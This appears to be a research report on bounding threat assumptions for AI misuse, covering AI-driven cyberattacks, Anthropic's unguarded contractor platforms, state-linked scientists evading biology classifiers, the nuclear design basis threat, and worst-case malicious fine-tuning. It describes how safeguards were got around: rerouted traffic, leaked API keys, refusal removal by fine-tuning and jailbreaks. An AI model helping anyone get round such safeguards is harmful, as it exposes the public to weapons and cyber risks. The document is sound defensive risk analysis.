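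The NCSC officials said that attackers had become faster, cheaper and more persistent but had exploited no new weaknesses. They said good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Martin (2026) adds in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that, in the NCSC's view, the AI tools gave typical attackers no new capability.

The agency describes a rise in the number of attempts more than in the harm each one can do. A capability test designed only to find new kinds of attack would have missed this rise. The description does not show whether more people were attacking or the same people were attacking more often.

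There are some signs that existing attackers became busier. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*, citing Reuters, reports that an American company contacted its attackers to give in to their demands, and they asked it to wait until they had capacity. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that AI had sped up break-ins more than collecting ransoms. If so, the number of attacks could grow faster than the attackers' income.

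On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. It did not name the attackers or announce any arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). American officials increasingly suspect that hackers linked to China carried out several recent breaches of federal systems (Hindustan Times, *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*). US agencies have not confirmed this, and China rejects the allegation. If the suspicion is right, one organisation could be responsible for many of the most prominent incidents.

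Several published figures look like measures of the number of attackers but count something else:

| Figure | What it counts | Why it is not a headcount |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | Internet addresses that the FBI listed | One attacker can use many addresses |
| 10,848 | Services running attack frameworks, on 8,105 machines | One person can run several, and some users may be legitimate testers |
| "Dozens" | Groups giving more decisions to AI agents | It covers only groups that one security company tracks |
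| 25%, up from 12% in 2025 | UK organisations reporting an AI-driven attack | One attacker can hit many victims, who may not know whether AI was involved |

The list of addresses comes from Constantin (2026), *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports the count of services, which comes from the security firm Infrawatch. CrowdStrike, another security firm, gave Johnson the figure of dozens of groups. The last row comes from a Databarracks survey of 500 IT decision-makers, described in CIR Magazine's *UK firms report rise in AI-driven cyber attacks*.

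Hacking groups may become harder to count, because one group that keeps changing its tools could look like several. Analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new malware for each attack, whereas investigators have traditionally identified groups by the tools they reuse.

Official incident counts can suggest that attacks are falling just before they rise. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that the agency handled 429 incidents a year earlier, nearly half of them nationally significant. The agency may have changed its categories, so the apparent fall may not be real. The latest figures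 also stop on 31 August, just before the rise that the NCSC described in November, so a developer who relied on the annual total would have planned for fewer attacks that autumn.

### Who is missing from the records

Goldstein and Sastry warn that undetected misuse may differ systematically from detected misuse. If it does, collecting more cases of detected misuse will not remove the bias in the records.

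Careless attackers are probably easier to find. Researchers told Axios that many early AI-assisted attacks involved basic mistakes, such as exposed servers and prompts left in malware. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates revealed the address of their own server and several passwords. Attackers who avoid such mistakes are more likely to be missing from the records, and they may also be the most capable, which would make attackers as a whole look less competent than they are.

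A company's records also leave out attackers who use other models. The NCSC's description suggests that this gap is large, since many attackers in autumn 2026 were using open models that no company monitors. Better safeguards could widen the gap. If they drive half of a developer's malicious users to open models, the developer will count half as many attackers, even though the same people are still attacking.

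The size of the problem is easy to see with some arithmetic. If every attacker had the same number of accounts and Anthropic were equally likely to catch each account, the number of attackers would be:

*attackers = accounts caught / (share of accounts caught × accounts per attacker)*

The next table applies this to the 832 accounts, using invented values for the two unknowns.

| Share of malicious accounts caught | 1 account per attacker | 10 accounts per attacker |
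|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,664 | 166 |
| 5% | 16,640 | 1,664 |

The highest estimate is 100 times the lowest. The total is the same whether Anthropic catches half of all accounts and each attacker has one, or it catches a twentieth and each attacker has ten. Even the highest estimate leaves out attackers who use other companies' models and the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues did not include. But 832 is not a safe minimum, because far fewer people could be behind the accounts.

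Two companies could try to estimate the total number of attackers from the overlap between their lists of banned attackers, just as two red teams can estimate how many weaknesses exist from the overlap in their findings. But the estimate would be too low, because Anthropic shares intelligence about attackers with other developers, which helps them ban the same people. The companies would also need to recognise the same person behind different stolen keys and false names.

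Records of misuse are better evidence of what attackers can do than of how many there are. One confirmed case is enough to show that a single person can break into 14 organisations with AI help, and correcting for bias in the records would not change that. A developer whose threat model rules out such an attacker should revise it, even without knowing how common such attackers are.

The absence of recorded misuse is much weaker evidence about attackers than a recorded case. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no misuse of Claude Fable or its Mythos-class models, apart from one case of illicit distillation. Attackers may have found the safeguards too strong, lacked access to the models, or escaped detection. Goldstein and Sastry add that attackers who ignored earlier AI systems may start using newer ones, so even a complete record of past misuse would not reliably predict future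 misuse.

An earlier NCSC assessment shows how hard it is to forecast what attackers will be able to automate. It judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing operations in which AI agents attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal supervision. The forecast was partly right, because people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the stolen data. But less of the work required a person, so the availability of skilled labour limited the number of attacks less than before.

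## Cases where planning on a fixed threat level failed

An organisation can misjudge its attackers for years without anyone getting hurt, because attackers may never exploit the mistake. In two cases from Anthropic and one from the American nuclear industry, planners had to revise their description of the attacker, but nobody has traced an attack to the original error.

### The contractors Anthropic left out

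In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It based this rating partly on its biological classifiers and partly on its vetting of the users it exempted from them.

The report did not account for people who worked for Anthropic indirectly. AI developers pay contractors to talk to models and rate their answers on human feedback platforms, and use the results to improve the models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's platforms between May 2025, when the company first deployed models with biological classifiers, and April 2026. They produced around 133 million exchanges, and the classifiers did not run on any of them.

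The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no alert reached a reviewer.

Outside vendors screened the contractors. Anthropic found that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", the least skilled attackers in its plans for these weapons. It believes a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026, for example as a red-teamer.

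The vast majority of contractors could also hold open-ended conversations. The 133 million exchanges were spread among 50,000 people, an average of 2,660 each, which is far more than the dozens of answers that Anthropic expects a novice to need. Anthropic is somewhat reassured that most conversations were short, but a patient novice could have spread a project over many short ones.

In a non-binding plan from October 2024, Anthropic had already proposed vetting partners whose work required weaker safeguards. It would judge how trustworthy the partners were and how beneficial their project was, to make up for the missing protection. The feedback platforms also lacked that protection, but the vetting there was often too weak to make up for it.

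Anthropic discovered the gap after publishing the February report, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). The Next Web's account does not explain what led the company to it. Because the flag had disabled logging, Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message that people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

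| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many Anthropic's staff then read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not stated |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

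The review is good evidence that contractors were not openly asking for help with weapons. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who had taken a red-teaming job, because their harmful questions would have looked like part of the work. By the rule of three, finding nothing in 30 random transcripts means that up to about 10% of the 378, or roughly 38, could still be concerning. Sonnet 5 may also have missed dangerous questions worded innocently.

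A better reason for reassurance is that very few people want to make a biological weapon. Righetti estimates 0.03 attackers per million STEM graduates a year. At that rate, the expected number among 50,000 contractors is 0.0015 a year, or about a 1-in-670 chance of at least one. At the top of Righetti's range for biology PhDs, 3 per million, the expected number is still 0.15.

But this calculation treats the contractors as a random sample of the population. If attackers had learned that the job gave access to an unguarded model, some might have applied for that reason. Righetti's baseline implies only two or three attempts a year worldwide, so a single such applicant would have mattered far more than the other 49,999 contractors.

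Another incident showed that some contractors were willing to misuse their access. In April 2026, an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few people at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks they had access to Claude Mythos Preview without biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. Mowshowitz thinks they are unlikely to have used the model for biological weapons and would worry more about distillation.

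Anthropic has since corrected its February rating. It now says the risk at the time was "low", one step above the published rating, and that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The correction makes sense even without any known harm, because a risk rating should reflect possible harm as well as actual harm.

Anthropic also concluded that similar problems it does not know about are now more likely. Mowshowitz agrees that this is the main worry. If someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them rather than found a jailbreak. A red team that spends thousands of hours attacking a classifier cannot reveal that some traffic never passes through it.

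An outside reviewer might have more success. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports. It did not request one for the August report, in which Anthropic disclosed the gap.

### Biological safeguards built for novices

Anthropic had overlooked its contractors, but it had considered trained scientists and decided that its early models could not help them much. In tests, 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic therefore designed its safeguards mostly to stop novices from getting help to recreate known weapons.

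This decision was reasonable if the tests were right. If an expert has the same chance of success with or without a model, the model adds no expected harm, no matter how many experts use it. Blocking advanced biology would then hinder legitimate researchers without making anyone safer.

The argument fails once a model gives experts even moderate help. In the hand calculation based on Righetti's baseline figures, biology PhDs account for 0.006 successful virus releases a year and STEM graduates for 0.002. A model that doubled the PhDs' chance of laboratory success but did not help novices would add another 0.006, three times the graduates' contribution. The same reasoning applies to state programmes, which these figures leave out.

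Anthropic says the evidence is no longer clear enough to rule out that its current models give experts this much help, though it does not claim to have shown that they do. The older safeguards depended on a confident negative result, which tests of the newer models do not provide.

The company also found that trained researchers at state-linked institutions were using its models for work with possible military uses. In May 2026, its biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The researchers appeared from the application to be civilians, but the work would take place at a military research institute.

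Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform routed traffic through the United States to get around the restrictions, and it used a service that kept no record of the conversations. Anthropic described this case and four others in its September 2026 threat report:

| Research | Claude's contribution | Response of the biological classifier |
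|---|---|---|
| Enhancing chikungunya virus | Editing research documents, after the initial block | Blocked the grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Planning studies, analysing data and editing | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Drafting a full grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
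| Cataloguing and optimising venom molecules | Developing the catalogue and the software | Largely allowed it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Computational work and progress reports | Largely allowed it |

The first two cases show that safeguards designed for novices can also obstruct experts when both want the same dangerous information. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks, but only with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models gave mainly clerical help, and much less help than a stronger model would have given.

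The focus on novices stopped working in the other three cases. The classifier allowed the orthopoxvirus project because it aimed to weaken a virus by removing a gene. But knowing which genes help a virus evade immunity could also help someone make it more dangerous. The venom and toxin projects concerned new molecules that could become either medicines or poisons. The classifier let most of this work through because it was designed to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophic harm.

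Anthropic stresses that these people are working scientists and does not claim that they meant any harm. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that "You are not seeing someone in a comic book kind of way" announce a plan to kill everybody. Some people do ask openly, and the same article mentions a Google report about someone who tried to get a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents from its Gemini model. Anthropic thinks such openness is often a sign that the person is not very sophisticated.

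Even an honest answer about a project's purpose may not reveal how the work will be used. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist in a similar programme today could truthfully describe a medical project to a chatbot without knowing what the government wanted it for.

Anthropic found no weapon or attack resulting from the five projects. It presents them as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely evade its controls, not as evidence of an imminent biological threat made worse by Claude. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, but most were ordinary civilian science, so the figure is not a count of attackers. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, which protects the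 scientists but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how dangerous the work was.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but in the venom and toxin cases it did so because the users had evaded its regional restrictions. A scientist doing the same research in a country where Claude is available would not have broken that rule. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days and changed the software to send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models. Before deploying the change, the operator ran a test to check that none of these requests reached Claude.

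Newer models have broader protections. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restricted a wide range of dual-use biology, meaning research that could help or harm people. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic later retrained the classifier to allow more harmless requests while still generally blocking harmful and dual-use research. A classifier that blocks experts will block some who are working on vaccines, so the company had to decide how many legitimate requests it was willing to refuse.

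Anthropic now argues that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Anthropic would check accounts and institutions and keep enough data to detect misuse. This approach makes sense because a classifier is given only the text of a conversation, and the same text can come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme. But it relies more on vetting, the step that failed with the contractors. Checking credentials would also do little to identify a genuine scientist at a genuine institute who works for a weapons programme without knowing its purpose.

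### The nuclear design basis threat

Nuclear regulators have been writing descriptions of attackers for much longer than AI developers have. Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has given power plants a design basis threat, the official description of the attackers they must be able to defeat. Before 2001, the public version described an assault by "several persons" with military training, hand-held automatic weapons and explosives they could carry. The attackers might have help from an insider who could provide information, disable alarms or join the attack.

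The NRC kept the exact number secret, but critics and press reports generally put it at three outsiders acting as one team, plus one insider. Plant operators used the description to decide how many guards to employ and where to place barriers. The NRC also used it to design mock attacks that tested the guards.

The number of attackers in a design basis threat is the size of one team, whereas the number in a calculation of expected harm determines how often attacks happen. A larger team mainly increases the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose that a plant's guards would defeat 95% of three-person attacks but only 40% of eight-person attacks. If a quarter of real attacks involved eight people and the rest involved three, the guards would defeat 81% overall, but mock attacks with three people would still give a result of 95%.

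The NRC had also revised its assumptions earlier, in response to two events in February 1993. A man drove a station wagon through the gate of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and into a turbine building, and later that month terrorists detonated a van bomb at the World Trade Center. The next year, the NRC added a vehicle bomb to the design basis threat.

On 11 September 2001, 19 hijackers attacked the United States in four coordinated teams. They had trained for a long time and were willing to die. Each team had four or five members, more than the three attackers the NRC had reportedly planned for at a nuclear plant, and the whole operation showed that one group could recruit and coordinate far more people than that. The comparison with a nuclear plant is imperfect, because the hijackers used aircraft and did not have to fight armed guards. Since they split into teams, the attacks also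 do not show that 19 people would attack one plant.

Evidence of this error was public within hours, so nobody needed an audit to discover it. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, but the outdated number did not cause those deaths, because no hijacker attacked a nuclear plant. However, the 9/11 Commission later found that the lead hijacker, Mohamed Atta, had considered attacking a nuclear facility near New York.

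In February 2002, the NRC ordered nuclear plants to strengthen their security. In April 2003, it issued a new design basis threat with more attackers, a wider range of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. Operators had until October 2004 to comply, more than three years after the September 11 attacks.

In 2005, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write a new rule and to consider, among other things, attacks by several large teams, help from several insiders, and threats from the air and water. The NRC's final rule, issued in 2007, covered attackers who were willing to die and could enter from several directions at once. It also added cyberattacks and bombs carried by boat. The NRC kept the number of attackers secret and did not require guards to defend against aircraft.

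In March 2006, GAO reported on how the NRC had chosen the 2003 threat level. It considered the process generally logical and well defined. Trained staff had studied intelligence about what terrorists had done elsewhere and recommended which abilities to include. GAO's concerns were about what happened to those recommendations.

The staff who assessed the threat also collected the industry's comments on their draft. The industry objected to some of the proposed weapons, and the staff then made changes that matched some of its objections. GAO concluded that this arrangement gave the industry an opportunity to influence the assessment, and made it look as though the staff had considered what plants could afford to defend against instead of what terrorists could do. The appearance of influence mattered, even without proof that the industry dictated the result, because the public could not check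 a secret number.

The NRC's commissioners then removed some weapons the staff had recommended. They based this decision on what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat, but had no explicit criteria for what was reasonable. GAO recommended that they develop such criteria and that a different office collect the industry's comments.

The NRC had a serious argument for limiting the threat. Private guards lack the weapons, intelligence and legal powers of an army, so they cannot be asked to defeat every possible enemy. No private company could operate a plant that had to withstand any attack. Since 1967, American regulations have exempted plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States", a rule that followed concerns about a possible attack from Cuba on a planned reactor in Florida. The NRC reasoned that the military and other government agencies were responsible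 for threats beyond the guards' abilities, including attacks from the air. In 2009, a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's decision to leave aircraft out of the design basis threat.

This is a good reason to limit what guards must do, but it is not evidence that larger attacks are unlikely. An official could believe that terrorists might send 12 people and still require a plant to defeat only six, if the police or the military could handle the rest in time. Someone would then have to check that they could. If the official recorded the threat as six, nobody would know that the other six needed attention. GAO in effect criticized the NRC for not sufficiently separating its judgement of the threat from its judgement of what guards should have to defeat.

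### Omitted people, an outgrown skill level and an outdated number

The errors in these cases affected different parts of the risk and came to light in different ways:

| | Anthropic's contractors | Biological safeguards | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Left people out | Attended mainly to novices after models had improved | Planned for too small a team |
| What it distorted | How many people could reach an unguarded model | How much AI could help skilled people | How strong a single attack could be |
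| Was the assumption ever sound? | No | Probably, for older models | Perhaps, on the evidence before 2001 |
| How it came to light | An internal discovery and a review of transcripts | Less conclusive tests and investigations of users | A catastrophe elsewhere |
| Known harm from the error | None | None | None |

The contractor gap, in the third row, matters most for preventing a repeat. Regular updates can catch an assumption that was once sound but no longer holds. Anthropic could ask with each new model whether it helps experts, and the NRC could compare its number with each new terrorist attack. But the February report was already wrong when Anthropic published it. Updating the number of exempted users every month would not have helped, since the contractors were not on the list.

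The cases also differ in how much they depended on AI. Terrorists became more ambitious without any help from the nuclear industry, and the contractors got their access through a software flag. But Anthropic's assumption about experts became doubtful because its own models improved, so the risk could change without the scientists becoming more skilled or more numerous.

The lack of known harm is weak evidence that any of these assumptions was safe. Cyberattacks are common enough that officials noticed the rise in autumn 2026 within weeks, but attempts to build biological weapons or attack nuclear plants are very rare. If the expected number of attackers among the 50,000 contractors was 0.0015, Anthropic would almost certainly have seen no attack during those eleven months, even if no vendor had screened the people it hired.

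## Methods for bounding the assumptions

When attackers are this rare, a developer cannot wait for an attack to test its assumptions. It can instead try to bound them by finding a limit that the true value probably stays within, or by working out how wrong an assumption would have to be to change a decision. The rule of three and forecasts from near misses do this for a red team's results. Other methods apply to the number of attackers, their strength and their access to the model.

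### The break-even count

A developer who doesn't know how many people will attack can still calculate how many attempts would be too many. In the uplift model by Clymer and colleagues, the harm an AI system adds each year is the number of attempts, multiplied by the increase in the chance of success and the damage per success. Setting this equal to the highest acceptable harm gives the break-even count:

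*a\* = T / (Δp × D)*

Here *T* is the threshold for added harm per year, *Δp* is the increase in an attempt's chance of success, and *D* is the average damage per success. The table applies the formula to three cases. The first and last use invented numbers, and the second uses Righetti's figures for STEM graduates.

| Case | Threshold per year | Increase in chance of success | Damage per success | Break-even attempts per year |
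|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic virus | 1,000 deaths | 0.1 | 500,000 deaths | 0.02 |
| Pandemic virus, Righetti's figures | 1,000 deaths | 0.0066 | 2.5 million deaths | 0.06 |
| Network break-ins | $100 million | 0.01 | $1 million | 10,000 |

In the first case, one attempt every 50 years is enough to reach the threshold. Nobody could rule that out by observation. By the rule of three, it would take 150 years without an attempt to lower the upper bound on the yearly rate to 0.02. OpenAI released ChatGPT four years ago. Even if nobody had tried to make such a weapon since then, the bound would be 0.75 attempts a year, and public records probably miss most attempts.

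The increase in the second case is much smaller because it covers the whole attack. Righetti's imagined AI system raises the chance of laboratory success by 10 percentage points, but the attacker then has a 33% chance of releasing the virus, and the release has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic. The break-even count is still only one attempt every 16 or 17 years, while Righetti's baseline implies 0.6 attempts a year by STEM graduates alone.

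The formula is more useful for common attacks. Analysts can often tell whether there are closer to 100 or a million break-ins a year, even though they cannot count them exactly. A developer can also watch for growth towards 10,000.

For rare catastrophes, it makes more sense to assume a number of attempts and solve for the increase in the chance of success. With one attempt a year and the first row's other values, the AI system could add no more than 0.2 percentage points to that chance. A trial could hardly confirm that either, because 1,500 people with AI would all have to fail under the rule of three, about ten times as many as took part in Active Site's whole trial.

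The break-even count is too high if the assistant attracts attackers. In the earlier example with three types of novice, 40 attempts a year led to $36.4 million of added damage with safeguards. If the threshold were $50 million, the formula would give a break-even count of about 55, or 15 more attempts. But people who attack only because the assistant exists add all of their expected damage, not just the part due to better odds of success, so about eight more attempts by such people would reach the threshold.

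Some developers have no number to use as the threshold. Anthropic says in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it cannot yet make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophic harm. It commits instead to finding the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. This approach is honest about the uncertainty, but it does not specify how many attackers would be too many.

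### Ranges instead of single numbers

An analyst can also give each factor a range and calculate how much each range contributes to the uncertainty in the total. The next table applies this method to Righetti's estimates for STEM graduates, leaving out operational success. The calculation assumes that the factors are independent and lognormally distributed. The last column shows each factor's share of the variance on a logarithmic scale.

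| Factor | 90% interval | High end divided by low end | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 10 to 40 million | 4 | 3% |
| Laboratory success | 0.1% to 4% | 40 | 23% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.003 to 0.3 | 100 | 35% |
| Release becomes an epidemic | 10% to 40% | 4 | 3% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 100,000 to 10 million | 100 | 35% |

The 90% interval for the product covers a factor of about 2,300. Knowing the exact number of STEM graduates would reduce this only to about 2,000. Knowing the exact rate of laboratory success would reduce it to 900, and knowing exactly how many people would try would reduce it to 500. Laboratory trials are therefore worth running, but research on attackers' intentions would reduce the uncertainty more if it could be done well.

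The result depends on the accuracy of the ranges. If experts are overconfident, all the intervals will be too narrow. If factors rise together, as when better odds of success attract more attackers, the true range for the total is wider than the calculated one.

A range also can't cover a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) attributes this partly to the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. It proposes that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios and combine them with quantitative estimates. For example, a developer who had asked in 2025 how someone might reach an unguarded model without a jailbreak might have thought of contractors.

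### Testing against the strongest plausible attacker

In a worst-case test, evaluators attack a model with more skill and money than nearly all real attackers have. If they can't make it dangerous enough to cross a threshold, weaker attackers probably can't either. Such tests matter most for open-weight models, which the developer cannot correct after release.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, run on gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released it. The test used malicious fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further to make it as harmful as possible.

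The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to research questions with a web browser, using specialist data that included laboratory procedures with errors inserted by another AI model. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, which make it easier to see what the researchers assumed:

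| Attribute | OpenAI's assumed attacker |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Strong knowledge of machine learning, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch |
| Knowledge of the field | Able to collect specialist data on biology or hacking |
| Organisation | Not stated |
| Infrastructure | Good systems for reinforcement learning |
| Money | Millions of dollars' worth of computing, for example |
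| Time | Not stated |

Even after this training, the model did worse than OpenAI o3 on all but one of the company's biology tests, where it was ahead by a point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. On simulated networks, neither model completed an attack without hints. Another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most biology tests. OpenAI released gpt-oss after its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" for biology, chemistry or hacking, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

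A worst-case test gives a true upper bound only if the evaluators are at least as good as the best attacker. Wallace and colleagues concede that they may not have met this condition, because their training data were limited and their software tools simple. They also did not restore the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

Allowing more attempts could also raise the bound. The researchers estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges if it had 367 tries at each. They think this many tries might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live network.

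Comparing a new model with existing ones can also miss risk that builds up over several releases. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by 5%, no single release would look like a large step, but the risk would have risen by 63% in total. The researchers make the same point without numbers, and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase.

The training that the assumed budget pays for will also get cheaper. If its cost fell by a factor of 3.6 a year, as the cost of image recognition once did, a $1 million project would cost about $21,000 after three years. That is within the $30,000 budget of Clymer and colleagues' novice, although the novice would still need the expertise. The released model will still be available then, so its developer would have to test against future attackers as well as today's.

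Removing a model's refusals is already easy and cheap. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra says her team found it trivial to strip the safeguards from several open-weight models. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says the training needed to remove them costs a few thousand dollars at most. Most people don't need to do this themselves, because the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts about 15,000 models that other users have already "uncensored". One skilled person's work can therefore serve any number of novices.

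Researchers have since treated worst-case tests as a basic requirement. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls them a necessary step before an open-weight release, and warns that ordinary tests, which just send the model questions, give a lower bound on the worst case. It says developers should also consider other kinds of tampering, such as merging two models or editing a model's weights directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says developers need to study malicious fine-tuning, but notes that it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

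Testing a safeguard against further training can show that it is weaker than it first seemed. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering the training data of protein models removed dangerous abilities and left others largely intact, but that the protection did not necessarily survive further training.

Evaluators can use a version of the same method on closed models by removing one safeguard at a time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of OpenAI's model that rarely refused requests for help evading screening when OpenAI switched off the separate classifiers. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. With all the safeguards on, the model had refused them all, so a test of the complete system would have missed the fault.

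### Limiting who has unguarded access

A developer that runs its own model can limit the number of potential attackers by restricting how many people have unguarded access. Excluding government users, Anthropic's exemptions in February 2026 covered up to about 10,300 people. At Righetti's rate for biology PhDs, 0.3 per million, the expected number of attackers among them is 0.003 a year, well below the break-even count of 0.02 in the first example. At the top of Righetti's range, it is 0.03, slightly above break-even, so restricting access lowers the expected number of attackers but may not bring it below break-even.

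The number of users provides less of a limit for Anthropic's service for the US government, which is open to any number of the millions of people with security clearances. If two million of them used it, the same rate would imply 0.6 attackers a year. Clearance checks should lower the true rate, and users can reach the service only through isolated government networks. With so many possible users, the case for safety depends on the quality of the vetting and monitoring.

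Anthropic tightened its exemptions in November 2025. It now grants them only to employees who can show a need, rather than to everyone, in large organisations. It also considers whether an organisation's work could substantially increase the risk of harm, and it pays specialist firms to look for leaked API keys from exempted organisations.

None of this would have covered the 50,000 contractors The Next Web described, who outnumbered the 10,300 exempted users almost five to one. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to its own service and to the versions hosted by Amazon and Google to check that they all block the same content. Running this simple test on the contractors' platforms might have shown that the classifiers were off.

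### Watching for change after release

Limits set before release can go out of date, so a developer also needs ways to notice when attackers improve. One way is a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a weakness. In May 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and by February 2026 it had raised the maximum to $45,000. By then, an average of more than 100 people a month had taken part, trying to get answers to eight harmful biology questions.

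The reward also affects the black market. Someone who can collect $45,000 legally has little reason to sell a jailbreak to a single novice with less than $30,000, who might have outbid the old maximum of $26,000. But two buyers paying $25,000 each would together exceed the new reward. Anthropic has said it will watch for jailbreaks selling for more than the bounty, which would be a sign that the programme no longer worked.

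Anthropic also pays threat intelligence firms to search public forums and hidden websites for jailbreaks. By February 2026, the firms had found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces. Anthropic says it cannot tell whether none existed or the firms had failed to get into the right places.

It had also planned to search past conversations for jailbreaks using slower, more accurate classifiers, but later gave this less priority because the results were not useful enough to act on. That was a loss for threat modelling, since such searches are one of the few direct ways to measure how many people are attempting jailbreaks.

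Anthropic's forecast about jailbreaks is a rare case where an assumption can be compared with what happened. In May 2025, the company predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would exist on at most one day in every five to ten. Nine months later, it knew of none, though it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that bounty hunters and outside testers reported privately.

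The forecast has performed well so far, but slow repairs make it less reliable. The share of days on which a jailbreak is available depends on how often one appears and how long it lasts. By the rule of three, finding no jailbreaks in nine months is consistent with a rate of up to four a year. The next table shows the share of days if four appeared each year and never overlapped.

| Time to fix each jailbreak | Days available per year | Share of days |
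|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 20 | 1 in 18 |
| 9 days | 36 | 1 in 10 |
| 18 days | 72 | 1 in 5 |
| 30 days | 120 | 1 in 3 |

Anthropic expected to fix many jailbreaks within 1 to 10 days, but allowed weeks or months for those that exposed a fundamental weakness. A few of these slower fixes could make the forecast wrong even if new jailbreaks remained rare.

Noticing a change is useful only if someone has to act on it. Under the May 2025 report, if Anthropic learned of a change that could materially weaken its argument, such as a significant change in the number of potential threat actors, the official in charge of the policy would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The deadline is clear, but the trigger has no numerical threshold. For common attacks, a break-even count could provide one.

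### How quickly risk rises when safeguards fail

The right deadline depends on how fast attackers could exploit a failure. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with their uplift model. In each run, novices start their attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment someone releases a universal jailbreak that completely disables the safeguards. The researchers average many runs to see how the rate of successful attacks changes.

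Risk rises gradually after a jailbreak appears, because people in the middle of an attempt still need time to finish it. In the published example, risk crosses the imagined developer's threshold after three months and later settles at a higher level. The developer allows itself one month to respond to a growing risk by improving the safeguards or restricting access to the assistant, and the researchers conclude that one month is short enough.

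That leaves the developer two months to notice a jailbreak. One that circulated privately for ten weeks before anyone reported it would exceed that margin, even if the rest of the simulation were right.

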